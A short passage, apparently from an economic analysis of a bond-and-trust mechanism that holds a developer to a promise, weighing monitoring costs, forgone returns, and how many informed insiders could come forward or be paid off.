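A developer that keeps its promise gets back the $500 million and the unused legal fund. It pays $2 million for monitoring and loses the $25 million to $50 million that the money in trust could have earned elsewhere. It may also have to defend itself against an occasional mistaken claim.

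The design depends heavily on how many people know the truth. If only two do, the chance that at least one comes forward falls to 36%, and the developer could buy both waivers for $110 million. The bond would then have to be about $910 million to make the developer wait for the filter.
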